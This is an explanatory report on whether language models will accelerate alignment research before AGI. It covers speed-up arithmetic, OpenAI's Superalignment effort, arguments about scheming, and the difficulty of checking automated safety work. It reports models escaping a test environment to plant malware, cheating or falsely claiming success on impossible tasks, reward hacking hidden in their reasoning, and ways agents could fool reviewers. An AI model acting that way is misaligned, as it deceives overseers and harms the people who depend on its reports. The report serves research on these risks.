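# When language models will speed up alignment research, and whether AGI will come first

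## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, whatever people use them for. Since about 2022, many alignment researchers have hoped that AI would speed up their field before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across all mental work. In the 2022 post "Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment", a researcher writing as Jozdien asked how long it would take to get generative models that noticeably accelerate alignment research, and "Would we reach AGI before then?"

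A generative model learns to predict data and can therefore produce more of it. A large language model does this with text, continuing from whatever opening it is given. In Jozdien's example, the prompt describes an asteroid about to strike, then introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast. A strong enough model continues with the broadcast that people in such a world would probably have heard. Jozdien hoped to get research the same way, by describing a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher and letting the model write what that researcher would write.

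This ambitious use requires a model far stronger than GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Jozdien was experimenting with. Even a stronger model would have another problem. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers a prompt that introduces "Alice, the world's best alignment researcher" and has her answer questions. If Alice does well on a benchmark of alignment tasks, the model may be writing as a brilliant and helpful researcher, but it may also be writing as a deceptive one who cooperates until she can do harm, or a confused one who only believes that she is the best.

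Jozdien's other proposed use was modest, and researchers could start work on it at once. They could train an existing model further on alignment writing, then have it criticise proposals or expand a rough idea into a full draft. They could also ask it for a large number of research ideas and hope that a few were good.

The timing matters because a laboratory might build AGI before the ambitious use becomes possible. Jozdien pointed out that it could do so through reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does) or by building a generative model into an agent that acts on its own. People still dispute whether models will become dangerous before they become useful. The two kinds of system are now harder to tell apart, since today's research agents are mostly language models that companies have trained further by reinforcement learning and given tools. "Generative model"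 therefore covers both the language model and the agents built on it.

Those agents can do research in either field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and adds that the company cannot assume alignment will keep pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety as an open question, and proposes metrics to help answer it. The same technology that helps alignment researchers may also bring AGI closer, so an estimate of when it will help them is not much use without an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

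### What counts as AGI

The term AGI is older than language models. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, traces one definition to a 1997 discussion of international security. It described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Many other definitions have followed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, compare eight and conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people forecasting different things.

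Forecasts of AGI can depend heavily on how it is described. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two descriptions sound similar.

At the lower end, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and adapts psychological tests to each. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% but was severely weak in long-term memory.

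The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a much higher bar. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines AGI as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the discussion under the group's earlier *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a reader asked whether this included the spatial thinking of an expert mechanical engineer, down to designing and programming a robot that could win a university competition, and was told that it did.

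The choice of standard for AGI can decide Jozdien's question before anyone looks at evidence. Most well-educated adults could not do alignment research, so an AI could meet the lower standard and still be of little use to the field, in which case AGI would have come first. An AI that met the higher standard, matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could do alignment research too, unless that happened to be one of the few exceptions. Otherwise, AGI by the higher standard can arrive before any noticeable help only if AI jumps straight from being nearly useless at alignment research to matching the best people in the field, which seems unlikely.

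A third standard, also on RAND's list, is an AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research and development. This standard most easily allows AGI to arrive before language models speed up alignment research, because a system might be excellent at making models more capable but poor at making them safe.

The top-expert standard suits the question best, since it marks roughly the point after which human work on alignment would add little. In this report, "AGI" alone means a system that meets that standard. The relevant date is when such a system first exists, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish from when people use it widely. The company that built it would probably have it first, and alignment researchers elsewhere might still be working with something weaker.

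### How much help

"Noticeably" is a low bar, and the superhuman researcher of the ambitious use is a very high one. People who disagree about when AI will help alignment research are often thinking of different points between them. It is worth keeping three thresholds apart:

- **Noticeable help** makes the field go about 1.5 to 2 times as fast. A year's progress takes six to eight months.
- **Large help** makes it go about 10 times as fast. A year's progress takes a little over five weeks.
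- **An AI that can take over the research** chooses the problems as well as working on them, and judges the results well enough that the work would continue if the people left.

The last of these depends on who can do the work, regardless of speed. An AI might be able to run the whole field and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Forecasters apply a similar test to programming. They define the Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

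### From faster tasks to faster research

Speed-up means how many times faster a field progresses with AI than it would without it. For capabilities research, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) compares two hypothetical versions of a leading AI project, one that may use AI to improve its algorithms and one that may not, with neither adding much computing power. If the project without AI needs five weeks to make the progress the other makes in one, the speed-up is 5. The same definition applies to alignment, but the speed-up is hard to measure because nobody can observe how research would have gone without AI, and alignment has no agreed unit of progress.

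Speeding up one task does much less for the whole than people tend to expect. Take a project of 100 working days and suppose that AI makes 70% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. The 70 days shrink to 7 and the other 30 stay as they were. The project now takes 37 days, so it goes about 2.7 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

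which in this case is 1/(0.3 + 0.07). The formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to computers with many processors.

Making the AI even faster would not help much. If it did its 70 days of work instantly, the project would still take 30 days, a speed-up of 3.3 times. The work the AI doesn't do used to take up 30% of the researchers' time and now takes up 81%. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate filling more and more of the day and limiting how fast the research can go.

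The same formula shows how far apart the thresholds are. An AI that works ten times faster than people must cover between 37% and 56% of the work to provide noticeable help, and all of it to provide large help. Even an AI that works a hundred times faster must cover about 91% to provide large help. A field could therefore reach a 2x speedup quite early by handing over its coding, then stay near there for years because people still had to decide what to try and interpret the results.

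Kokotajlo and Lifland reason this way about a future AI that codes better than any human. They suppose that it makes coding about 100 times as fast, but estimate that AI research as a whole would go only 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and discuss what to do next. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes a scenario in which progress is slow for the same reason. In that scenario, AI becomes very good at well-defined problems with clear answers, and scientists learn to separate such problems from the rest of their work, but these problems make up only part of the job.

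The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same size, but it may not. An AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could save time by running fewer of them, even if it couldn't make each one faster. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an exchange about forecasts of this kind, accepts this but argues that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process. Both claims seem right. The formula is a good guide when AI takes over tasks within a fixed way of working, but less reliable when AI changes what researchers choose to do.

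Several other quantities look like speed-up and are easy to confuse with it:

- **Labour acceleration.** *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines this by asking how much faster a company's employees would have to run to be as useful as the AI assistance. A 5x acceleration of labour does not make research go 5x faster, because research also needs computing power, and faster employees do not bring more of it.
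- **Value uplift.** This is how many times more useful work a person produces with AI. Someone who uses AI to draw thirty charts in the time that one used to take has sped up that task thirtyfold, but if only two of the charts were worth having, the gain in value is far smaller.
- **Time horizon.** In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means that an AI should succeed half the time at tasks which take a human expert two hours. It measures how hard a task the AI can manage, and an AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score, which a good deal of alignment research is not.

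### Accumulated progress

Suppose alignment research runs at 2x for two years and then at 10x for six months, after which AGI arrives. The first two years produce four ordinary years of progress, where an ordinary year is the progress the field would make in a year without AI. The last six months produce five more, for a total of nine ordinary years of progress in two and a half calendar years.

How much progress alignment research makes before AGI matters more than when it crosses any one threshold. If the field reaches 10x only one month before AGI, large help has come first, but that month yields just ten months of ordinary progress. A field that stays at 2x for five years makes ten years of ordinary progress without ever getting large help. Nobody knows how much work the problem needs, or whether ten ordinary years would be enough.

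Capabilities research speeds up too, and this can cancel the benefit. Imagine that AGI is ten ordinary years of capabilities research away. Without any help from AI, alignment researchers have ten years. If AI doubles the speed of both fields, AGI arrives in five years and alignment has again made ten ordinary years of progress, exactly as before. If alignment goes at 2x while capabilities go at 4x, AGI arrives in two and a half years and alignment has made only five. The field is working twice as fast and is worse off than if AI had helped nobody. (The real case is probably a little kinder, since AGI also depends on chips and data centres, which companies cannot build much faster just because their software research has sped up.)

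The forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland shows how severe this could get. They start from an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. They guess that human researchers alone would need about four years to get from there to an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher on the same terms, with a 15% chance that the first such coder could already do it. They assume that AI speeds up the work 5 times at the start of that stretch and 25 times by its end. In their simulation, the median length of the stretch is 0.3 years, or less than four months. If alignment research ran at 2x throughout, it would get about seven months of ordinary progress while capabilities research got something like four years. They warn that their figures rest substantially on intuition, and they have since replaced the model, so the exact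 numbers deserve little weight, though the arithmetic would work the same way with less extreme ones.

By September 2026 OpenAI had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents could also often complete very large software projects when checking the results was easy and took few resources, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). People at OpenAI still set research priorities. They had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

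## Arguments about which would come first

In 2022 no AI could do alignment research, so anyone asking whether AI help with alignment or AGI would come first had to reason from general principles. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the hopeful case that March in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He wrote that people might not be able to solve alignment completely, but that they could pursue the smaller goal of building an AI capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors.

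Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either, because alignment research needs little contact with the outside world, and an AI that holds some things back is still useful if it sometimes offers something helpful. The argument depends mostly on a further claim, that judging an idea is easier than having it. Leike asked what the best of a hundred alignment ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. If people can pick out the good one, then buying more computing power can make up for a shortage of talented researchers.

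Leike also named the main drawback, which is that day-to-day alignment research looks much like other machine-learning research, so by the time AI contributed much to alignment it might already be automating capabilities work. This concern has held up well, and OpenAI now expects one kind of automated researcher to work in both fields. Leike was also right that a system can be useful without being superhuman, as OpenAI's research intern is. It is much less clear whether people can pick the good alignment idea out of a million.

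### The Superalignment team

OpenAI turned the proposal into a project in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a vast scale to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI set a four-year target and promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

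The four years were for solving the whole problem. In an interview that month, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the automated researcher should be mostly done in three years, by mid-2026, which left a year to use it. This schedule depended on somebody building a capable enough model. His team had tried hard to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

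Leike expected AI to take over the work one kind of task at a time. He wanted it to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks because the work left to people limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). If people keep 1% of the work, the field can go at most 100 times as fast, and if they keep 0.1%, at most 1,000 times. Each task could be small, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiment, so no AI would need to pursue a goal over months. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that nobody can suggest a good next experiment without knowing what the whole project is for. Leike answered that people could put the larger goal in the prompt and train the AI on their judgement of each suggestion, without waiting years to see how the project turned out.

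Leike also thought a fast takeoff was reasonably likely, which raises the question of why an AI that could do alignment research wouldn't first be used to build a stronger AI. He pointed out that large training runs take months, during which people can use the existing system for alignment research. He added that if AI helped alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment would gain more, because far fewer people work on it.

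That last argument depends on what "equally" means. Speeding up both fields by the same factor does not help alignment catch up with capabilities, for the reason given earlier. But suppose 300 people work on alignment and 3,000 on capabilities, and each field receives AI labour worth another 3,000 people. The alignment workforce grows elevenfold while the capabilities workforce only doubles. Leike's argument works in the second case, but only if companies choose to divide the AI labour that way.

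OpenAI's record on this is poor. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team said that it never received anything close to its 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for more chips. One of them said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. The company told Axios, in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), that it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research. Fortune (2024) reported eight more departures by August, including that of John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

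The team never got its resources, so its fate can't show whether its method would have worked. But it is evidence against the assumption that a company will give alignment a large share of its AI labour when products need the same chips. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* likewise predicts that even if there were a period in which AI could safely help, most companies across the industry would use it to race ahead on capabilities.

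Mid-2026 has passed, and OpenAI's research intern is much more useful than GPT-4 was but still far from doing 99% of alignment research. The deadline for solving the whole problem is mid-2027.

### The case that danger comes before usefulness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the premise that a helpful system could also be safe. In the 2022 MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thought that people might manage alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that in practice they must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if they had got it wrong. Leike's plan avoids this problem only if the assistant is too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky also argued that people could not safely rely on checking an AI's output, because no output simple enough for them to check would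 be powerful enough to save the world.

Soares described a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to carry over to many kinds of new problems but its alignment does not. If that happens, an assistant's good behaviour beforehand is only weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary that Soares reviewed and broadly endorsed, gives the clearest account of why useful research might bring danger with it. Its example is an AI that looks about as safe as such a system could be. Developers build a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, train it to predict text, then use a very small amount of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one human alignment researcher would. The researcher, again called Alice, is a decent person, so a perfect imitation of her would be safe.

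The model begins by learning shallow patterns, such as that Alice moves on to another neuron when she finishes examining one. Once she has examined every neuron in the network, she has to work out what they mean together, and the shallow patterns don't help predict what she does next. Soares argues that the model can keep predicting her work only by acquiring general habits of pursuing goals, such as removing obstacles, gaining knowledge and options, and asking what the project is for. Without these habits it would drift, perhaps going back to the first neuron. But the habits serve almost any goal, and when the model reflects on what it is trying to achieve, it may settle on a goal that nobody gave it.

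Soares argues that a model learning to predict Alice would pick up her persistence but not her decency. Text is full of people pursuing goals, but it has far fewer examples of what a good person refuses to do in a very strange situation. Ordinary good behaviour is also weak evidence of motive. If Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a bad way to get paperclips. A model can therefore predict her very well without learning what she cares about. Soares was about 85% confident in this argument, while Karnofsky thought the danger was real but much less likely.

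They agreed, however, that if developers push AIs to do creative things that people cannot do, and reward them mainly for results, the AIs will learn to seek power and resources, and to avoid bad behaviour only where an overseer would catch it. Karnofsky had chosen imitation as the example because it was much safer than this kind of training. Companies have since relied more and more on reinforcement learning, so the systems they build are closer to the kind both men considered dangerous than to the imitation-trained kind they disagreed about.

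A participant in the 2022 discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* summed up Yudkowsky's position more bluntly, as the belief that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would inevitably be trying to kill people. Today's agents are strong evidence against that, if "help" includes running experiments and writing the code for them. Soares's argument is harder to test because it concerns research that changes the direction of the field. An agent that did such research without acquiring dangerous goals would be evidence against his argument, but agents that work on questions people have chosen provide little evidence either way.

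### Whether people could check the work

An assistant that can't do harm directly could still give people a bad alignment method that they go on to use. Critics of Leike's post pointed out that if developers train an AI to produce proposals that reviewers like, they also train it to produce proposals that fool reviewers. In one participant's invented example, 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A promising proposal picked at random then has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, and further selection for looking good won't improve the odds.

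Another participant replied that the same count would be a reason to reject nearly all persuasive work by humans. This reply seems right, because researchers do not pick at random from everything that looks convincing, and neither would an AI that was trying to get the answer right. The count is a serious problem only if the AI was trained to look convincing, and an AI that imitated existing research would not have been trained for that.

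A better objection came from cryptography. One participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had already spent learning to recognise a good cipher. Judging a cipher may well be easier than inventing one, but only for people who have learned how. Alignment researchers still disagree about what good work in their field looks like.

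Leike conceded that people on their own would probably not be able to reject every bad proposal, but he hoped they could with help from AI critics. He said they could mistakenly reject many good proposals, since more computing power would supply others, as long as they did not accept bad ones. Filan later asked whether the critics might learn to write criticism that merely sounds right.

Leike proposed a way to measure whether models report the problems they can detect. Someone plants a subtle flaw in a piece of work. Researchers train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and ask another copy to criticise the flawed version. If the first copy usually spots the flaw but the second seldom mentions it, the model can detect problems that it does not report. The test suits alignment because nobody needs to know the right answer to the original question, only that the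 altered version is worse. It would still miss a mistake that nobody thought to plant, such as a wrong assumption shared by the whole field.

Later developments have made the dispute more important but haven't settled it. Redwood Research found that in software, agents do best where results are easy to check. If the same is true in alignment, they will help first with the parts of the field where people can already recognise a good answer.

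### A usable period in between

On a middle view, research skill and the capacity for harm grow at different rates, which could leave a period when AI is very useful and people can still control it. Leike told Filan that the order in which these skills arrive is an empirical question. He wanted to measure how well models lie or copy themselves out of a company's computers, and compare that with how much they help.

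People's guesses in 2022 varied widely. One participant in the discussion of Leike's post expected five to ten years or more of useful alignment work from AIs that could not yet deceive their developers. Another thought there was a roughly 50% chance that AI would start to drive its own improvement before it produced progress on alignment.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, proposes an order of work for such a period. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that there is "a real shot" at automating the research safely, beginning with work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. A great deal of that work could then help them automate the conceptual part safely. In *AI for AI safety*, he also argues that it is crucial to direct the labour of the most advanced AIs towards safety. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny would try to lengthen the period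 by training AIs in the skills that safety research needs, so that full automation of that research comes earlier relative to more dangerous abilities. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* credits them with openly acknowledging that this may speed up AI in general, but considers the idea bad, since much of what makes an AI good at alignment research also makes it good at AI research.

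More AI labour would not be enough if alignment needs a different kind of thinking. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* compares the problem to digging. It may be all sand, which enough AI labour will shift, or there may be bedrock underneath that only a breakthrough can get through. An AI capable of that breakthrough would probably also be more dangerous, so the period when AI can do the necessary work and is still safe to use would be shorter or might not exist.

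Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online comment that AIs were improving faster at software and mathematics than they were getting worse in their behaviour or better at covert sabotage. Kwa said that both misbehaviour and skill at sabotage would have to jump suddenly for AI to become seriously dangerous by the time it doubled the speed of research. Kwa acknowledged that there were no good tests of alignment or research taste, and said that worsening misbehaviour combined with stalled research taste would be a reason to reconsider.

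The comparison is useful, but it cannot show when AI will become dangerous, because nobody knows how much capacity for harm is too much. Even if that capacity rises slowly, it can reach a dangerous level first if that level is not far above today's. How often a model misbehaves is also a poor measure of how much damage it could do, since a more capable model may misbehave less often but do far more harm when it does. The person Kwa was answering similarly argued that today's AIs may not be dangerous, but that this is little evidence about the safety of an AI that could double the speed of the research that matters most.

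Since then, danger and usefulness have begun to overlap. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI models under evaluation got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, faking identities and planting malware over months. The attack makes it hard to believe there will be a long period in which AI can help with research but can't do serious harm, although people did eventually catch the models, and it does not show that they wanted to escape human control for good. If there is a usable period, it has probably already begun, and people will have to get help from systems they also need to guard against.

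### How agents overtook prediction

Jozdien's version of the hope did not depend on this kind of guarding, at least in its ideal form. A pure predictive model produces whatever is likely to come next, whereas an agent looks for whatever best achieves a goal. If someone asks a predictive model for a story about getting a lot of paperclips, it will probably describe a person buying them at a shop. An agent told to get as many as possible has a reason to do something much more extreme. A model that merely predicted what a good alignment researcher would write might therefore produce the research without pursuing a goal by extreme means. Soares disputes this idea in his argument about Alice.

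The ambitious use would work only if language models stayed ahead of every other approach until they were strong enough to solve alignment directly. Jozdien thought this unlikely, partly because language models were not really separate from reinforcement learning, which might turn a strong enough language model straight into an agent.

The worry about agents was largely correct. Language models stayed ahead, but as agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than as pure predictors. Leike hoped to rely on small tasks with human feedback on every step, and that hope has held up only a little better. He had said it was "very unclear" whether this approach would keep up with rewarding a model for the final result. OpenAI's agents now work for hours at a time, though people still often step in.

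Jozdien seems to have been too pessimistic about what would follow. Reinforcement learning has so far produced much of the help with alignment research, although the concern was that it might bring AGI before that help arrived. AGI by the top-expert standard has not arrived. It is still unknown whether a much stronger model trained only to predict text would have been safe, or could have done original alignment research, because companies found it more profitable to turn their models into agents.

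## Why alignment research could be harder to automate than capabilities research

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score an agent's work. A company that wants an agent to write code that runs faster can time the code and train the agent on the result, but nobody has such a direct measure of whether a piece of alignment research is right. If AI improves fastest at work that people can score, it may speed up capabilities research long before it does much for alignment. AGI could then arrive sooner, and alignment researchers could make less progress before it than if AI had sped up neither field.

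### Three ways of judging research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people tell good work from bad. Sometimes they check whether a number went up, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In what he calls normal science, which includes most of physics and biology, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. Scientists in these fields keep correcting their answers through experiments and mathematics, and have mostly come to agree over time. In conceptual research, people can only think about the work and argue over it. His examples include philosophy and futurism, where disagreements tend to last.

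The grouping depends on how people can check the work, regardless of how hard the thinking was. Relativity was a major conceptual leap, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. A topic can also move from one group to another. Early writing about AIs that deceive their trainers was conceptual, but researchers can now test some of its claims on real models.

Capabilities research has many metrics to improve and involves a good deal of normal science. Alignment research also has some metrics, such as how often a model engages in reward hacking (raising its score in a way that defeats the purpose), and much of the rest is normal science. For example, in one study that Carlsmith lists, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that this hid the model's cheating without removing it. But alignment research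 also includes conceptual work, such as proposing methods that nobody can test yet or building a safety case, which is an argument that a particular system is safe to use.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, while alignment researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Their experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. That could change if standard training methods turned out to produce scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers might then have to train many models from scratch to find a method that doesn't.

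Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, although he thinks people may be able to build a good automated researcher without major conceptual advances. He suggests experiments that could make such work easier to check. Researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people do better with AI help. Or they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce the results with the model's help. If the physicists succeeded, that would be some reason to trust the method on unanswered questions.

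Companies also have reason to work on this problem, because they want AI to devise business strategies and cancer treatments, which are hard to judge. Alignment researchers could borrow any methods the companies find. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but he points out that companies may automate capabilities research first and get to these harder fields only late in a takeoff, when little time is left and systems are much more dangerous. Mistakes also do less harm in capabilities research. A company can try again if an agent's cheating ruins a training run, but it might not get another chance if similar cheating puts a serious flaw into a safety case.

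### Results that nobody can safely observe

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) is a note for colleagues on the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute. Griffin writes that researchers want feedback that is both direct and safe, but often have to give up some of one to get the other. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but may kill the patient. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but reveals less about what the drug will do in a person.

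In Griffin's example, a company wants to train an AI to make money. It could reward the AI for the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a whole company that the AI is allowed to build up by any legal means. The feedback becomes more direct and the risk grows at each step, but even a reckless company could probably learn from several failures at the last step. Researchers can answer vague questions about capabilities in a similar way. It may be hard to say whether an idea for a new training method is good, but eventually someone trains a model with it and sees whether the model scores better.

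The equivalent test in alignment would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it turned on people. Researchers can use safer substitutes, but an AI might pass all of them and still fail the real test. Nor is it wise to reward research for looking good to human evaluators, for the reason that Leike's critics gave in 2022. (Griffin does not claim that building more capable AI is safe, only that capabilities researchers can usually measure their results without the measurement being the dangerous part.)

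This argument is about AI much stronger than today's. When current models misbehave, as in the attack on Hugging Face, people can observe it, survive and change the training. How much the argument matters therefore depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, which Griffin names as one of the main disagreements. If ability grows in small steps, each generation is a fairly good test of the next, but after a sudden jump, all the evidence people had gathered safely would be from a different sort of system.

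In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK institute, gave a small example of training that did not carry over to a new task. In about 2022, Irving's team at DeepMind had a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it would write horrible racist poems. Later models generalise better, but Irving doesn't think anyone should count on this when AI passes human level.

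### A false safety assessment without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how people could also fail to align an AI but believe they had succeeded, even if the agents helping them were not trying to deceive anyone.

The argument is about a succession of agents, each more capable than the last. People use the current agent to do alignment research on the next one. They then combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, they deploy that agent, and it helps them assess its own successor. The argument assumes that the first agent is not scheming. It also leaves out the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because people would at least know that they had failed.

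Alignment research could be harder to automate because of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which competent experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, hardly anyone could define exactly what a picture of a bus looks like, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can train an AI to do it too. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. If people train an agent on their own flawed ratings, it will learn their mistakes, and they are unlikely to notice those mistakes when they review its work.

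Human scientists make errors like this too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they abandoned this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In alignment research, a mistake could go unnoticed until a deployed AI behaves in a misaligned way.

Bowkis and colleagues think two of these tasks matter most. One is deciding what to conclude about alignment from a measurement. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do great harm and see what it does, so they measure proxies, such as its answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of a weaker model that they have deliberately given a flaw. Suppose they train a small model to lie and find an internal signal that reveals when it is lying. Someone still has to judge whether a much larger model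 that learned to deceive without their help would show the same signal.

The other task is combining the evidence, which can go wrong even if every study is correct.

### How shared blind spots add up

Suppose that researchers run five tests on a model, and that each test misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five tests miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

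or about 0.03%. But if the tests share one blind spot, so that a fault which gets past one gets past them all, the chance is 20%, which is 625 times higher. Looking at each test's record separately would not reveal the difference.

Even a partial overlap in what the tests miss can remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose that none of the five tests can detect 5% of faults, and that the tests are independent on the rest. Each test can still have an overall miss rate of 20%, but all five together miss about 5% of faults. Adding fifteen more tests that can't detect those same faults would hardly change that.

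This makes a large difference to how safe people should think the model is. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that it has the fault, and a sound model always passes. If it passes all five tests and the tests are independent, the chance of a fault falls to about 1 in 28,000. If the tests completely share a blind spot, it falls only to 1 in 46. Banks made a similar, expensive mistake before 2008, when they priced mortgage investments using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen, and so badly underestimated how many loans could go bad together.

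Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find that the next agent is probably not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, such as that training mostly picks out one character from the many a model has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong. A careful reader could spot that assumption, but other links between the papers are harder to see, because the agents that wrote them may have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the people reviewing them may have the same biases. The links between studies can also change. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it was unable to do so fails at once.

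Human alignment researchers also share many assumptions, but a thousand copies of one model could provide much less independent judgement than a thousand people would. Checking the work with another company's model should help, though probably less than it seems, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

### Why people may miss an AI's errors

An agent that learns from human approval stops making the mistakes its reviewers catch, so most of its remaining mistakes are ones they miss. Irving told 80,000 Hours about a similar effect in the game of Go. A program trained for long enough against one fixed opponent learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. Human reviewers are like that fixed opponent unless they improve as fast as the agents do.

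AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test can read. Anyone who noticed this could fix it in seconds. But models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an agent might give the test away in a way no reviewer would check for. Agents also produce far more work than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Eventually, agents may make arguments that people cannot follow at all.

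The paper cites AI developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that errors get worse on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These results are good evidence that models will misreport work they can't do, but weak evidence that people will be fooled, since many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch.

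One possible remedy is to train agents on related tasks that people can score. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design better ones. But such training can be no better than the existing tests, and people can check whether it worked only if they can already judge the harder task of designing tests.

Another approach is to have AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge, which breaks a hard question into easier ones. Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which people played both debaters and argued over physics problems. A dishonest debater could win by making a long, complicated, false argument in which neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong with it, which did not persuade the judge. Irving says there is still no good solution. Debate also has no satisfactory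 way to combine many uncertain, correlated pieces of evidence, as a safety assessment requires.

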